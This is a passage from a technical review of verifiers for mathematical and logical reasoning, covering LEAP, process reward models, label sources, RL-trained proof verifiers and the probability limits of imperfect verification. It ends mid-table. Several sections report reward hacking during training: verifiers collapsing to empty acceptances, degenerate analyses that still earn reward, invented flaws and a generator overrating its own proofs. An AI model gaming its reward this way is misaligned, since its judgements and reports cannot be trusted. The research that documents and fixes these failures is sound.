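The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The penalty equals the KL divergence of the new score from the old one, plus a constant that depends only on *p₀*, so it is smallest when the score hasn't changed. For an example that originally scored 0.95, the constant is 0.20, which is the whole penalty if the score stays at 0.95. If the score falls to 0.60, the KL divergence is 0.33 and the penalty rises to 0.53.

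The penalty sets the overall level of the scores, which the contrastive term does not. Under the contrastive term alone, scores of 0.09 for a good example and 0.08 for a bad one are as good as 0.9 and 0.8. With the penalty, the lower pair is worse if the original verifier gave the good example 0.9. LEAP applies the penalty only to good examples, presumably because applying it to bad ones would preserve the mistakes that the training is meant to remove.

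The table compares the four versions of LEAP. The average scores follow from the accuracy areas in the paper.

| Version | Average score, provable goals | Average score, non-provable goals | AUROC | Verifier's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 91.7% |
| Look-ahead | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 91.7% |
| Look-ahead, verifier retrained without the penalty | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 62.0% |
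| Look-ahead, verifier retrained with the penalty | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 91.4% |

Retraining with the penalty cut the average score of non-provable goals by more than half and left the average for provable goals almost unchanged. AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.94, an increase well outside the error bars.

When Zhao and colleagues retrained the verifier without the penalty, LEAP performed worse than it did with the original verifier. Both averages fell by between a fifth and a quarter, which fits the idea that the contrastive loss pushes all scores down together. But that can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC also fell, and a uniform shift wouldn't change the order of the scores.

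The drop in MNLI accuracy also suggests that the drifted verifier recognised entailment less often. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a classifier that never answered "entailment" but handled the other two labels as well as before would score about 61%. The drifted verifier scored 62.0%. But it still gave provable goals an average score of 0.68, so it hadn't stopped recognising entailment altogether. Determining what went wrong would require its accuracy on each label.

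The verifier's behaviour drifted even though Zhao and colleagues froze all of DeBERTa's original parameters, trained only the embeddings of 32 extra tokens added to its input, and used a validation set to decide when to stop. The number of parameters that training can change is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's judgements will change.

### Other evidence on staying close

The penalty uses only pairs from EntailmentBank, yet it preserved the verifier's accuracy on MNLI. *RL's Razor* (2025) may explain why. In its experiments, the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the original, measured only on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot about other tasks. If the same holds for verifiers, limiting the divergence on EntailmentBank should also limit forgetting on other datasets. But the relationship may be weaker than those experiments suggest, because *Retaining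 by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across several models and datasets.

The penalty in LEAP acts on the verifier's outputs, whereas a later method acts on the model's internal representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, for reward models that predict which of two responses people will prefer. Such a model is usually a language model with its text-generating output layer replaced by a new layer that produces a score. The new layer starts with random values, and training it can distort the general-purpose representations that the language model had learned. To prevent this, the method keeps the old output layer as well and trains the model to generate text and score responses at the same time. The version that worked best overall trained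 the model to generate the responses that people had preferred.

With 40,000 training pairs, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on new examples of the same kind, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a different kind of dataset. The larger gain on unfamiliar data is consistent with the method protecting general knowledge. Freezing the language model and training only the scoring layer gave the worst results, 63.9% and 68.6%.

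In both studies, the best verifier came from training that changed the pretrained model but limited how far it could move. Unrestrained training was worse than no training in LEAP, but better than freezing in the study by Yang, Ding and colleagues. One difference is that LEAP's verifier had already learned to judge entailment, so new training could erase more of what it had learned. Another is that Yang, Ding and colleagues' reward models used the standard contrastive loss, whose gradient fades.

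The benefit is also less clear for judging reasoning than in the overall figures. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 pairs scored 65.3% without the text-generation term and 65.2% with it. A variant with a simpler scoring layer reached 69.3%. Label smoothing, an older technique that discourages overconfident outputs, beat all three at 77.4%. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the simpler variant raised the score from 69.5% to 79.2%.

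A verifier trained on narrow data can be less accurate on unfamiliar data, even when it doesn't collapse. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied verifiers that judge whether a database query correctly answers a question. A fine-tuned classifier scored 0.785 on data like its training data but 0.670 on databases it hadn't seen. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 0.710 on the unseen databases.

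Staying close to the pretrained state preserves a model's faults along with its knowledge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language model, differed systematically in the values they favoured. These differences came from the underlying language models and persisted even when the reward models had the same training data. LEAP's penalty likewise discourages changes to every original score on a good example, including scores that were high only because the deduction and the goal share many words.

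### What the retrained verifier learned

LEAP's verifier initially judged whether a statement entails the goal, but its new training examples don't quite match that task. The good deduction can come from anywhere in the correct proof, so it need not entail the goal. In the eagle proof, one of the three possible good examples pairs "Eagles eat animals" with the goal "Eagles are carnivores." The statement doesn't entail the goal, because something that eats animals may also eat plants, as bears do.

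On such an example, the contrastive term raises the score, while the penalty holds it near its original value. If the verifier could set each score independently, and *q* were close to 0, the two terms would balance at p = (1 + p₀)/2, halfway between the original score and 1. An intermediate deduction that originally scored 0.10 would end up at 0.55, enough to count as a proof at a threshold of 0.5. The real effect is probably smaller because only 32 embeddings are trainable. But the training still pushes the verifier towards predicting whether a statement is *on the way* to the goal, which is closer to utility than to entailment.

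That prediction is useful when the verifier guides a search, but less suitable for deciding whether the search has succeeded. LEAP uses the same score for both.

Even after retraining, LEAP doesn't check whether a deduction follows from its premises. The verifier would give "Greta flies south every winter" the same score whether the theory supported it or not. Retraining can lower that score only indirectly, by teaching the verifier to give lower scores to pairs that resemble those in earlier false proofs. Zhao and colleagues measured only whether LEAP distinguished provable from non-provable goals. They didn't have people judge the steps, which Bostrom and colleagues did for SCSearch, so the AUROC of 0.94 is little evidence of how many of LEAP's proofs are valid.

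The verifier could also have learned shortcuts from the training data. People wrote all the good deductions and T5-small wrote all the bad ones, so it could have learned to recognise T5-small's style. It can't have relied on style alone, because T5-small writes every deduction at test time and the retrained verifier still did better. More seriously, it may have learned to notice when a goal doesn't fit the theory's subject, because every non-provable goal in training belongs to another question. The same was true of the test by Bostrom and colleagues that a plain classifier could pass. In practice, false claims are often about the right subject but wrong in a detail, and this shortcut would miss them.

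A comparison with a plain classifier supports this concern. Zhao and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model to predict from the theory and the goal whether the goal was provable, as Clark and colleagues had done for RuleTaker. The model writes no proof, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.90, better than LEAP with look-ahead alone and not far below the retrained version.

### Distractors and fictional creatures

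Zhao and colleagues also tested LEAP on multiple-choice questions, where it had to pick the provable goal from four options. In one setting, the theory contained only the premises needed for the proof. In the other, it also contained *distractors*, true statements that don't help prove the goal. Random guessing would score 25% in either setting.

| System | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
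|---|---|---|
| LEAP, base | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| LEAP, look-ahead | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| LEAP, look-ahead and retrained verifier | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Plain classifier | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Retraining the verifier helped most when there were distractors, raising accuracy by 19 points. Distractors give the search more irrelevant material to combine, so it has more chances to find something a weak verifier accepts. But the retrained version still did worse than the plain classifier, and far worse than GPT-3 with five examples.

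Part of the problem is that LEAP had trained only on theories without distractors. When Zhao and colleagues included distractors in training, LEAP's accuracy rose to 0.80. The plain classifier scored 0.73, but it was trained on the easier data, so the comparison doesn't show that LEAP would be more accurate if both had the same training data.

GPT-3 is also about 175 times larger than LEAP, and its result may be partly due to garbled wrong options. In one, from a sample prompt in the paper, the earth's horizon "causes stars to occur in new york night". Five examples like that could be enough to teach a model to choose the fluent option without consulting the theory, which would help explain why GPT-3's accuracy jumped from below chance to 0.96. If the wrong options in the test are also garbled, the test is a poor measure of reasoning for all of the systems.

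PrOntoQA avoids this weakness because its wrong goals are as fluent as its right ones and concern the same fictional creatures. For this test, GPT-3.5 took over selection and deduction. It also judged whether the finished chain proved the goal, so the verifier only guided the search. Zhao and colleagues used 100 questions for each proof length and kept the verifier they had retrained on EntailmentBank.

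Look-ahead clearly helped on this test. On three-step proofs, LEAP answered 81% of the questions correctly, whether or not its verifier was retrained. *Selection-inference*, a similar method without look-ahead, got 65%, and ordinary step-by-step prompting got 72%.

The evidence for retraining is much weaker. On five-step proofs, accuracy was 73% with the retrained verifier (error bar 64% to 82%) and 70% with the original (61% to 79%), a difference of three questions. The original verifier scored 70% with a version of look-ahead that favoured deductions contradicting the goal as well as those entailing it, because many of PrOntoQA's false goals can be disproved. When Zhao and colleagues went back to scoring entailment alone, the original verifier got 74%, one question more than the retrained one.

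## Training experiments: verifiers for long solutions and written proofs

LEAP and NLProofS checked short proofs built from a fixed list of premises. In a longer mathematical text, each step can depend on anything written above it and on theorems the reader is expected to know. A process reward model therefore scores each step in the context of all the earlier text. The division into steps is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at blank lines.

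Training compares each score with a label. If step *i* has label yᵢ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and the verifier gives it a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, the usual loss is

loss = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Unlike LEAP's contrastive loss, this loss gives each score its own target.

Getting the labels is the hard part. An answer key isn't enough, because a solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps. Researchers have mostly used three sources of labels: people, the success of continuations sampled from a step, and the judgments of strong language models.

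### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The neutral label separates validity from utility and lets users of the data decide how to treat those steps. Labellers stopped at the first negative step, which reduced the cost and simplified the comparison with whole-solution labels.

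Human labels have errors too. To join the project, labellers had to agree with the researchers on only 75% of a set of screening questions. To make the most of the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mainly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current verifier had scored highly. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, so PRM800K probably has few examples of an invalid argument with a right answer.

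The generator solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the resulting verifier chose among many attempts. In a smaller experiment, the large verifier replaced the human labellers, and step labels again produced better verifiers than one label per solution. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from the large verifier than from the answer key. Lightman and colleagues think this is because grading by the answer key marks wrong arguments as correct when they reach right answers. But they graded every selected solution by its final answer, so these results don't directly measure how often the chosen arguments were valid.

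### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a second language model, the "completer". Given a solution up to some step, the completer finishes it several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The step's *soft* label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. Its *hard* label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

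These labels measure a step's utility, which can differ a lot from its validity. Suppose the problem is "The first *n* odd numbers add up to 100. What is *n*?" One solution begins, "1 = 1² and 1 + 3 = 2², so the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²." The formula is true, but two cases don't prove it. Almost any continuation will still reach the correct answer, 10, from *n*² = 100, so the invalid step gets a label of 1.

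Another solution begins, "The odd numbers from 1 to 2*n* − 1 are evenly spaced, so their sum is *n* times the average of the first and last." This step is valid but leaves more algebra to do. If algebra errors lead to a wrong answer in two of the completer's eight continuations, the soft label is 0.75, lower than the label for the invalid step.

Hard labels also depend on how many continuations the completer writes. If each continuation from a step has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. More continuations make the label more accurate when the step is valid and the problem is hard, but less accurate when the step is invalid and the completer sometimes recovers from the error or guesses the answer.

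Wang and colleagues saw signs of the second problem when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time, but accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because of false positives. An older method counted a step as correct if an NLI model matched it by entailment to any step of a reference solution. This method was right 61% of the time with DeBERTa, the model used for LEAP's verifier, and 76% with a much larger model.

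Generating continuations also takes a lot of compute, because every step needs several. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this by using binary search to find the first wrong step. It tests a step in the middle of the solution, then searches the earlier or later half depending on the result. This saves many tests, but it relies on the labels changing from correct to incorrect only once.

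### What the label type changes

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each. They tested each verifier in two ways. In the first test, the verifier chose the best of eight solutions, and the chosen solution was graded by its final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, the verifier had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that accepts everything gets zero.

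| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best error detection from the fewest samples, but the new continuation labels were slightly better for choosing answers. A majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%, better than any of the verifiers. Continuation labels may teach a verifier to predict the final answer, which would explain the difference, because approving a bad argument for a right answer doesn't lower a verifier's score at choosing answers. On 259 olympiad-level solutions with right answers but bad arguments, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's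 data found the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

Continuation labels did best on easy problems. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the verifier trained on the new continuation data beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On one olympiad-level part, it scored 19.4 against 50.7 for the human-label verifier and accepted only 41% of the correct solutions. This low acceptance rate fits the calculation above, since a completer that can rarely finish a hard problem will mark valid steps as wrong. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data erred in the opposite direction, accepting 94% of correct solutions on the same problems and finding only 7% of the errors.

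The type of label also affects how to combine step scores into a proof score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating each as the probability that its step is correct. If the scores instead predict eventual success, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. A solution with a 50% chance of success after each of three steps would score 0.125. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for verifiers trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for verifiers trained on other labels.

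To solve this, they kept a sample only if the continuations and a language model's judgment placed the first error at the same step. The two labelling methods make mistakes for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either label alone. About 40% of the samples passed, and training on those worked about as well as training on all the samples with the model's labels. A seven-billion-parameter verifier trained on a larger version of this filtered dataset scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that had supplied the judgments.

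In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) later labelled steps without an answer key. They had one model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that they had labelled by hand, the vote was right 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A verifier trained on the majority-vote labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that could see the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer misleads the labelling model, so that it approves flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong.

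Voting removes random mistakes but not those the model makes every time. *SCAN* (2025) describes labelling by a large model as distilling its ability to detect errors into a smaller one, and the smaller model presumably also learns to miss the kinds of errors that the large model misses.

### Verifiers that write an analysis

The process reward models of Lightman, Wang and Zhang and their colleagues return their scores directly. A *generative verifier* writes an analysis before giving a score, which lets it redo a calculation or test a claim on an example. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that generative verifiers typically choose better solutions than direct scorers built on the same model, but take longer to run.

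Writing an analysis before giving a verdict doesn't always improve a verifier. Rahman and colleagues trained one version of a verifier to explain each step before judging it and another to give only verdicts. The first scored 65.7 on ProcessBench and the second scored 67.5. Both versions learned by imitating written checks. Most recent proof verifiers are instead trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own analyses and is rewarded for those that end in the right verdict.

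In a common version, the model writes several analyses of the same proof, for example eight. An analysis gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. Training then subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes every word of an analysis more or less likely according to the result. If six of the eight verdicts are right, the six correct analyses get +0.58 each and the two wrong ones get −1.73 each. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that proof.

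This procedure needs only one label per proof, which suits proofs whose steps are hard to separate. But one label is a weak training signal for an analysis thousands of words long, and a model can match the label even when its reasoning is bad.

### ProofVerifier

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 20,904 labelled proofs for this kind of training. The problems come mostly from mathematics competitions. Some of the proofs are reference solutions or student work, but language models wrote most of them. A model might write a proof from scratch, rephrase a reference solution, or fill in key steps that the researchers had removed. The last method tends to produce subtle gaps like those people leave.

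To label the generated proofs, they asked DeepSeek-R1 for three judgments and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash for one each, and kept a proof only if all five agreed. They then grouped the proofs into *slices* that shared a problem source, generation method and generating model. People checked a sample from each slice, and the researchers discarded the whole slice if the rate of agreement between human and model judgments fell below a threshold, which rose from 75% to 90% over three rounds of checking.

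Only 18 of the 30 slices passed, so unanimous judgments are often wrong. One slice contained reference solutions from the USA Mathematical Olympiad that GPT-5-mini had rephrased. People checked 13 proofs from this slice that all five judgments had rejected, and about nine were correct. In another slice, all five judgments had accepted 19 of Gemini's proofs for problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and about six of those proofs were wrong.

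In the accepted slices, the labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers kept the slices with high agreement on those same samples. Requiring unanimity also removes proofs on which the models disagree, which are likely to be the hardest to judge.

Early in training, the verifier tended to accept proofs with a brief comment and write much more when rejecting them. The standard weighting gives each analysis the same total influence regardless of length, so each word of a short analysis counts for more. When short acceptances earned rewards, they quickly became more common, until the analyses were almost empty.

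The same weighting also increases the penalty for a short acceptance that is wrong, so length alone can't explain the failure. The mix of labels probably contributed, because about two-thirds of the training proofs are valid and a verifier that accepted every proof would be rewarded about two-thirds of the time.

When every word instead had equal weight, long analyses dominated and the verifier learned to ramble. Yang, Wang and colleagues settled on a mixture of 60% the first weighting and 40% equal weight per word. The table shows the effect on a 200-word acceptance and a 2,000-word rejection.

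| Weighting | Weight of a word in the short analysis, relative to the long one | Short analysis's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per analysis | 10 times | 50% |
| Equal weight per word | the same | 9% |
| Mixture | about 5 times | 34% |

A verifier with two possible verdicts is often right by chance. Some analyses repeated themselves or broke off into confused remarks about the output format, but still received the full reward because they ended in the correct verdict. This behaviour then spread, and training often collapsed within five to ten updates, despite a KL penalty on how far the model moved, much like the one that stabilised LEAP's verifier.

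The fix was a second language model that checks each analysis for repetition, loops and unsupported conclusions, and cancels the reward if it finds them. It flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of the analyses in one stretch of training, and a manual check found it right about 96% of the time. With both fixes, training stayed stable for more than 300 updates. But the second model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis that places the error in the wrong step still gets the full reward if the proof is invalid.

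### How accurate ProofVerifier is

The main test had 238 proofs with human labels, of which 59% were valid. It included proofs on which the labelling models had disagreed.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% |

The three models started at almost the same level, but the larger ones gained more. All three finished above GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (74.5%), which had helped label the training data.

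Overall accuracy hides a high false-positive rate. Yang, Wang and colleagues sorted the invalid proofs by type of error, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model rejected 62% of those with unjustified assumptions, 57% of those with incomplete logic and 56% of those that relied on invented results. These figures imply that it accepted about 43% of invalid proofs, down from 56% before training, and about 90% of valid proofs both before and after. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more invalid proofs, but about a quarter of the proofs the trained model accepted were invalid.

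In each ablation, the researchers removed one kind of variety from the data and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 74.1% with fewer generating models, 72.9% with fewer problem sources and 69.9% with fewer generation methods. Each ablation also removed more than half of the data, so the experiment can't fully separate variety from quantity. But quantity doesn't explain all of the differences, because limiting the problem sources left more data than limiting the generating models and still hurt accuracy more. With too few generation methods, the trained model also did worse than the untrained one.

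Before reinforcement learning, Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate the labelling models' analyses. This made the model's reasoning worse, probably because it copied the style of the analyses, and the researchers dropped that stage.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had already tried to keep verifiers from reaching right verdicts for wrong reasons. Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the first training proofs on the same scale. If the mathematician's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier's basic reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

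Under this reward, a verifier can invent a flaw in a bad proof without losing any reward, as long as its score is right. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. The new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score of 0 supported only by an invented flaw should get no reward.

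The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it. Some of the increase could therefore come from analyses that merely look convincing. Expert grades of the new analyses would settle this, but the paper reports none.

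The second check also makes automatic labelling possible. The verifier analyses a new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews each analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped from the dataset.

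This differs from a majority vote because a few confirmed objections can outweigh many acceptances. Suppose a proof has a subtle flaw that each analysis finds with probability 0.2. If 16 analyses are independent, a majority will almost never find the flaw, but at least one will 97% of the time. That figure is too optimistic in practice because analyses by one model tend to miss the same flaws. The method also needs a reliable way to dismiss false alarms, because if each analysis has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a valid proof, at least one of the 16 will do so 56% of the time.

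Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in their last two rounds of training, and report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. They then used the verifier's scores to train a proof generator. At first, the generator often rated its own proofs as correct when the verifier could easily find flaws. So they had it write an assessment of each proof, and based 24% of its reward on the assessment's accuracy.

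The generator used a large search to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so the verifier helped produce valid arguments. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, but the results don't show how often an invalid proof would also pass them all.

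### The leading approach in 2026

The most successful recipe now builds on this idea. It starts with a strong reasoning model, rewards the analysis as well as the verdict, and uses repeated checks, giving objections more weight than approvals. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applied it to a 35-billion-parameter model, using a meta-verifier to compare each analysis with an expert's. The system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight. It achieved a Rough F1 score of 82.1 on a held-out set of proofs, clearly beating GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

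Such a strict rule is practical only if false alarms are rare. If each check independently rejects 5% of valid proofs, eight checks together will reject about a third of them. ProofVerifier, DeepSeekMath-V2 and this system used different tests, so we can't tell from their results exactly how much each ingredient contributes.

Another way to discourage lucky verdicts is to reward the verifier for locating the error. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took step labels from a formal proof checker and based 70% of the reward on them. For a flawed proof, this part of the reward is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. If the proof contains both correct and incorrect steps, a verifier that labels every step the same way earns zero for this part.

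With equal training, their four-billion-parameter verifier beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. Training the same model to solve mathematics problems improved its reasoning but barely changed its ability to check proofs. This complicates the link that Liu and colleagues found between a model's reasoning ability and its skill as a verifier.

General models with no verifier training still did better than the small trained verifier on most of the tests. On a set of olympiad proofs graded by humans, the small verifier's accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs, was 66.4%, while Claude Fable 5.1, given only instructions, reached 85.4%. A small trained verifier takes less compute to run many times, but for a single judgment, the size and quality of the underlying model can matter more than the training method.

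## Mathematical analysis: what an imperfect verifier can guarantee

All of these verifiers make mistakes, and their users usually combine many scores, whether over the steps of a proof, the deductions in a search, or multiple attempts at the same problem. Probability theory shows how the mistakes accumulate in each case.

### Combining step scores

Suppose a verifier's step scores are *calibrated*, so that 95% of the steps it scores at 0.95 are valid. If every step of a ten-step proof scores 0.95, the chance that the whole proof is valid still depends on how errors are spread across proofs.

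| How the errors fall | Chance that all ten steps are valid | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Together: 5% of proofs have ten invalid steps and the rest have none | 0.95 | lowest score |
| Independently | 0.60 | product of the scores |
| Apart: half of the proofs have exactly one invalid step | 0.50 | one minus the sum of the error chances |

No other pattern of errors can take the chance below 0.50 or above 0.95. In general, for calibrated scores p₁ to pₙ,

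1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ chance that all steps are valid ≤ min pᵢ

NLProofS, which scores a proof by its weakest step, therefore uses the most optimistic value that the step scores allow.

The range widens as proofs get longer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the example of 100 independent steps that are each valid 99% of the time. On average 99 of them are valid, but the chance that all 100 are valid is only 0.37. The lowest score would still be 0.99.

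The minimum and the product of the step scores can also rank proofs differently. Suppose one proof has three steps, each scored 0.90, and another has twenty, each scored 0.95. The minimum is higher for the longer proof (0.95 against 0.90), but the product is higher for the shorter one (0.73 against 0.36). Writing out obvious steps also lowers the product noticeably, unless the verifier scores them very close to 1. Five restatements scored 0.97 each lower it by 14%.

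*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the product of calibrated step scores can be badly calibrated. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time and are each scored 0.5. The product of the scores is 0.25, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

Multiplying the step scores gives the exact probability that the whole solution is valid, even when errors are dependent, if each score is the probability that the step is valid *given that all the earlier steps are valid*. A verifier trained on PRM800K should learn something close to this, because the labellers stopped at the first bad step. But the scores would have to be accurate at every position among the solutions that are still correct at that point, and ordinary calibration tests don't check this. For example, *Calibrated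 Decision Rewards* (2026) used 100 labels to cut the average gap between step scores and observed accuracy on ProcessBench from 7.3 percentage points to 1.1, but this single-step result doesn't settle whether the product of the scores is accurate for whole solutions.

The product of the step scores has no such justification for verifiers trained on continuations. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that the product and the minimum both did poorly for these verifiers. The maximum did much better, as did the average of the odds, p/(1 − p), which also gives most weight to high scores.

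### False positives from taking the maximum

LEAP's rule of taking the highest-scoring deduction makes sense for goal entailment, since one true statement that entails the goal is enough to prove it. But the risk of a false positive grows quickly with the number of deductions.

Suppose a goal is non-provable and the verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each irrelevant deduction. The chance that at least one of *n* such deductions passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33% for 20 deductions and 87% for 100. To keep this chance at 5% for 100 deductions, the verifier's error rate could be only about 0.05%. When LEAP uses look-ahead, *n* is closer to the number of deductions it generates during look-ahead than to the number it keeps, because it selects the ones that score highly.

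Real errors are probably correlated, since a verifier will make more of them on goals that share many words with their theory. Suppose that the verifier passes 20% of irrelevant deductions for one goal in ten and none for the others. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a false proof is about 10% after either 20 or 100 deductions. Correlation therefore lowers the overall rate of false proofs but concentrates them on certain goals. For the vulnerable goals in this example, a search through 20 deductions finds a false proof 99% of the time. An error rate measured on single deductions can't distinguish correlated errors from independent ones, so a test has to run the whole search.

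### The ceiling on filtering

A verifier that filters complete attempts has a different limit. Iyengar proved that the success rate levels off at the share of accepted attempts that are correct. This share depends heavily on how often the generator is right.

Suppose that 1% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 90 correct and 495 wrong, so only about 15% of the accepted attempts are correct. Drawing a million attempts would give the same percentage. For 90% of the accepted attempts to be correct, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.1% of the wrong ones.

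The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an attempt is correct start at 1 to 99, and acceptance multiplies them by 90/5 = 18. A second verifier with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the share of correct attempts to 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's. If both verifiers accept the same wrong attempts, the share stays at 15%.

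The same formula implies that a weaker generator has more errors among its accepted attempts, even if the verifier's error rates don't change. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found this pattern in programming tasks, where the verifier was a set of unit tests and a larger set of hidden tests was used to determine which programs were correct. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

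In the same experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong programs were penalized, even with no penalty for computation. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so answers accepted after many attempts are more likely to be wrong. In the example above, if a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1, each accepted attempt is worth −0.69 on average, so not answering would be better.

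One practical response is to use the verifier only to reduce the number of solutions experts must read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this with a system that proposes possible errors, then checks whether they are real. The goal is to reject more invalid solutions while losing few valid ones, and the system improved this trade-off on three mathematical benchmarks.

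### How far a stricter threshold helps

The 15% ceiling applies to a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold usually rejects more wrong attempts, at the cost of more sampling. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how much can be gained this way. Their analysis uses the *ROC curve*, which plots the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F as the threshold varies. For a generator that answers a given question correctly with probability π, the accuracy of accepted attempts is

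accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

As the threshold rises, T and F usually both approach zero, and the accuracy approaches a limit that depends on their ratio. This ratio is the slope *s* of the ROC curve at its starting point:

limit = sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

If 1% of attempts are correct, a slope of 18 gives an accuracy limit of 15%, a slope of 99 gives 50%, and a slope of 891 gives 90%. Dorner and colleagues proved that picking the highest-scoring of *N* attempts has the same limit as *N* grows. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the slope is infinite or some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one.

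The limit depends only on the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. Suppose a verifier ranks the most persuasive 1% of wrong answers first, then every correct answer, then all other wrong answers. Its AUROC is 0.99. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the accuracy of the highest-scoring attempt is as follows.

| Number of attempts | Accuracy of the highest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|
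| 1 | 20% |
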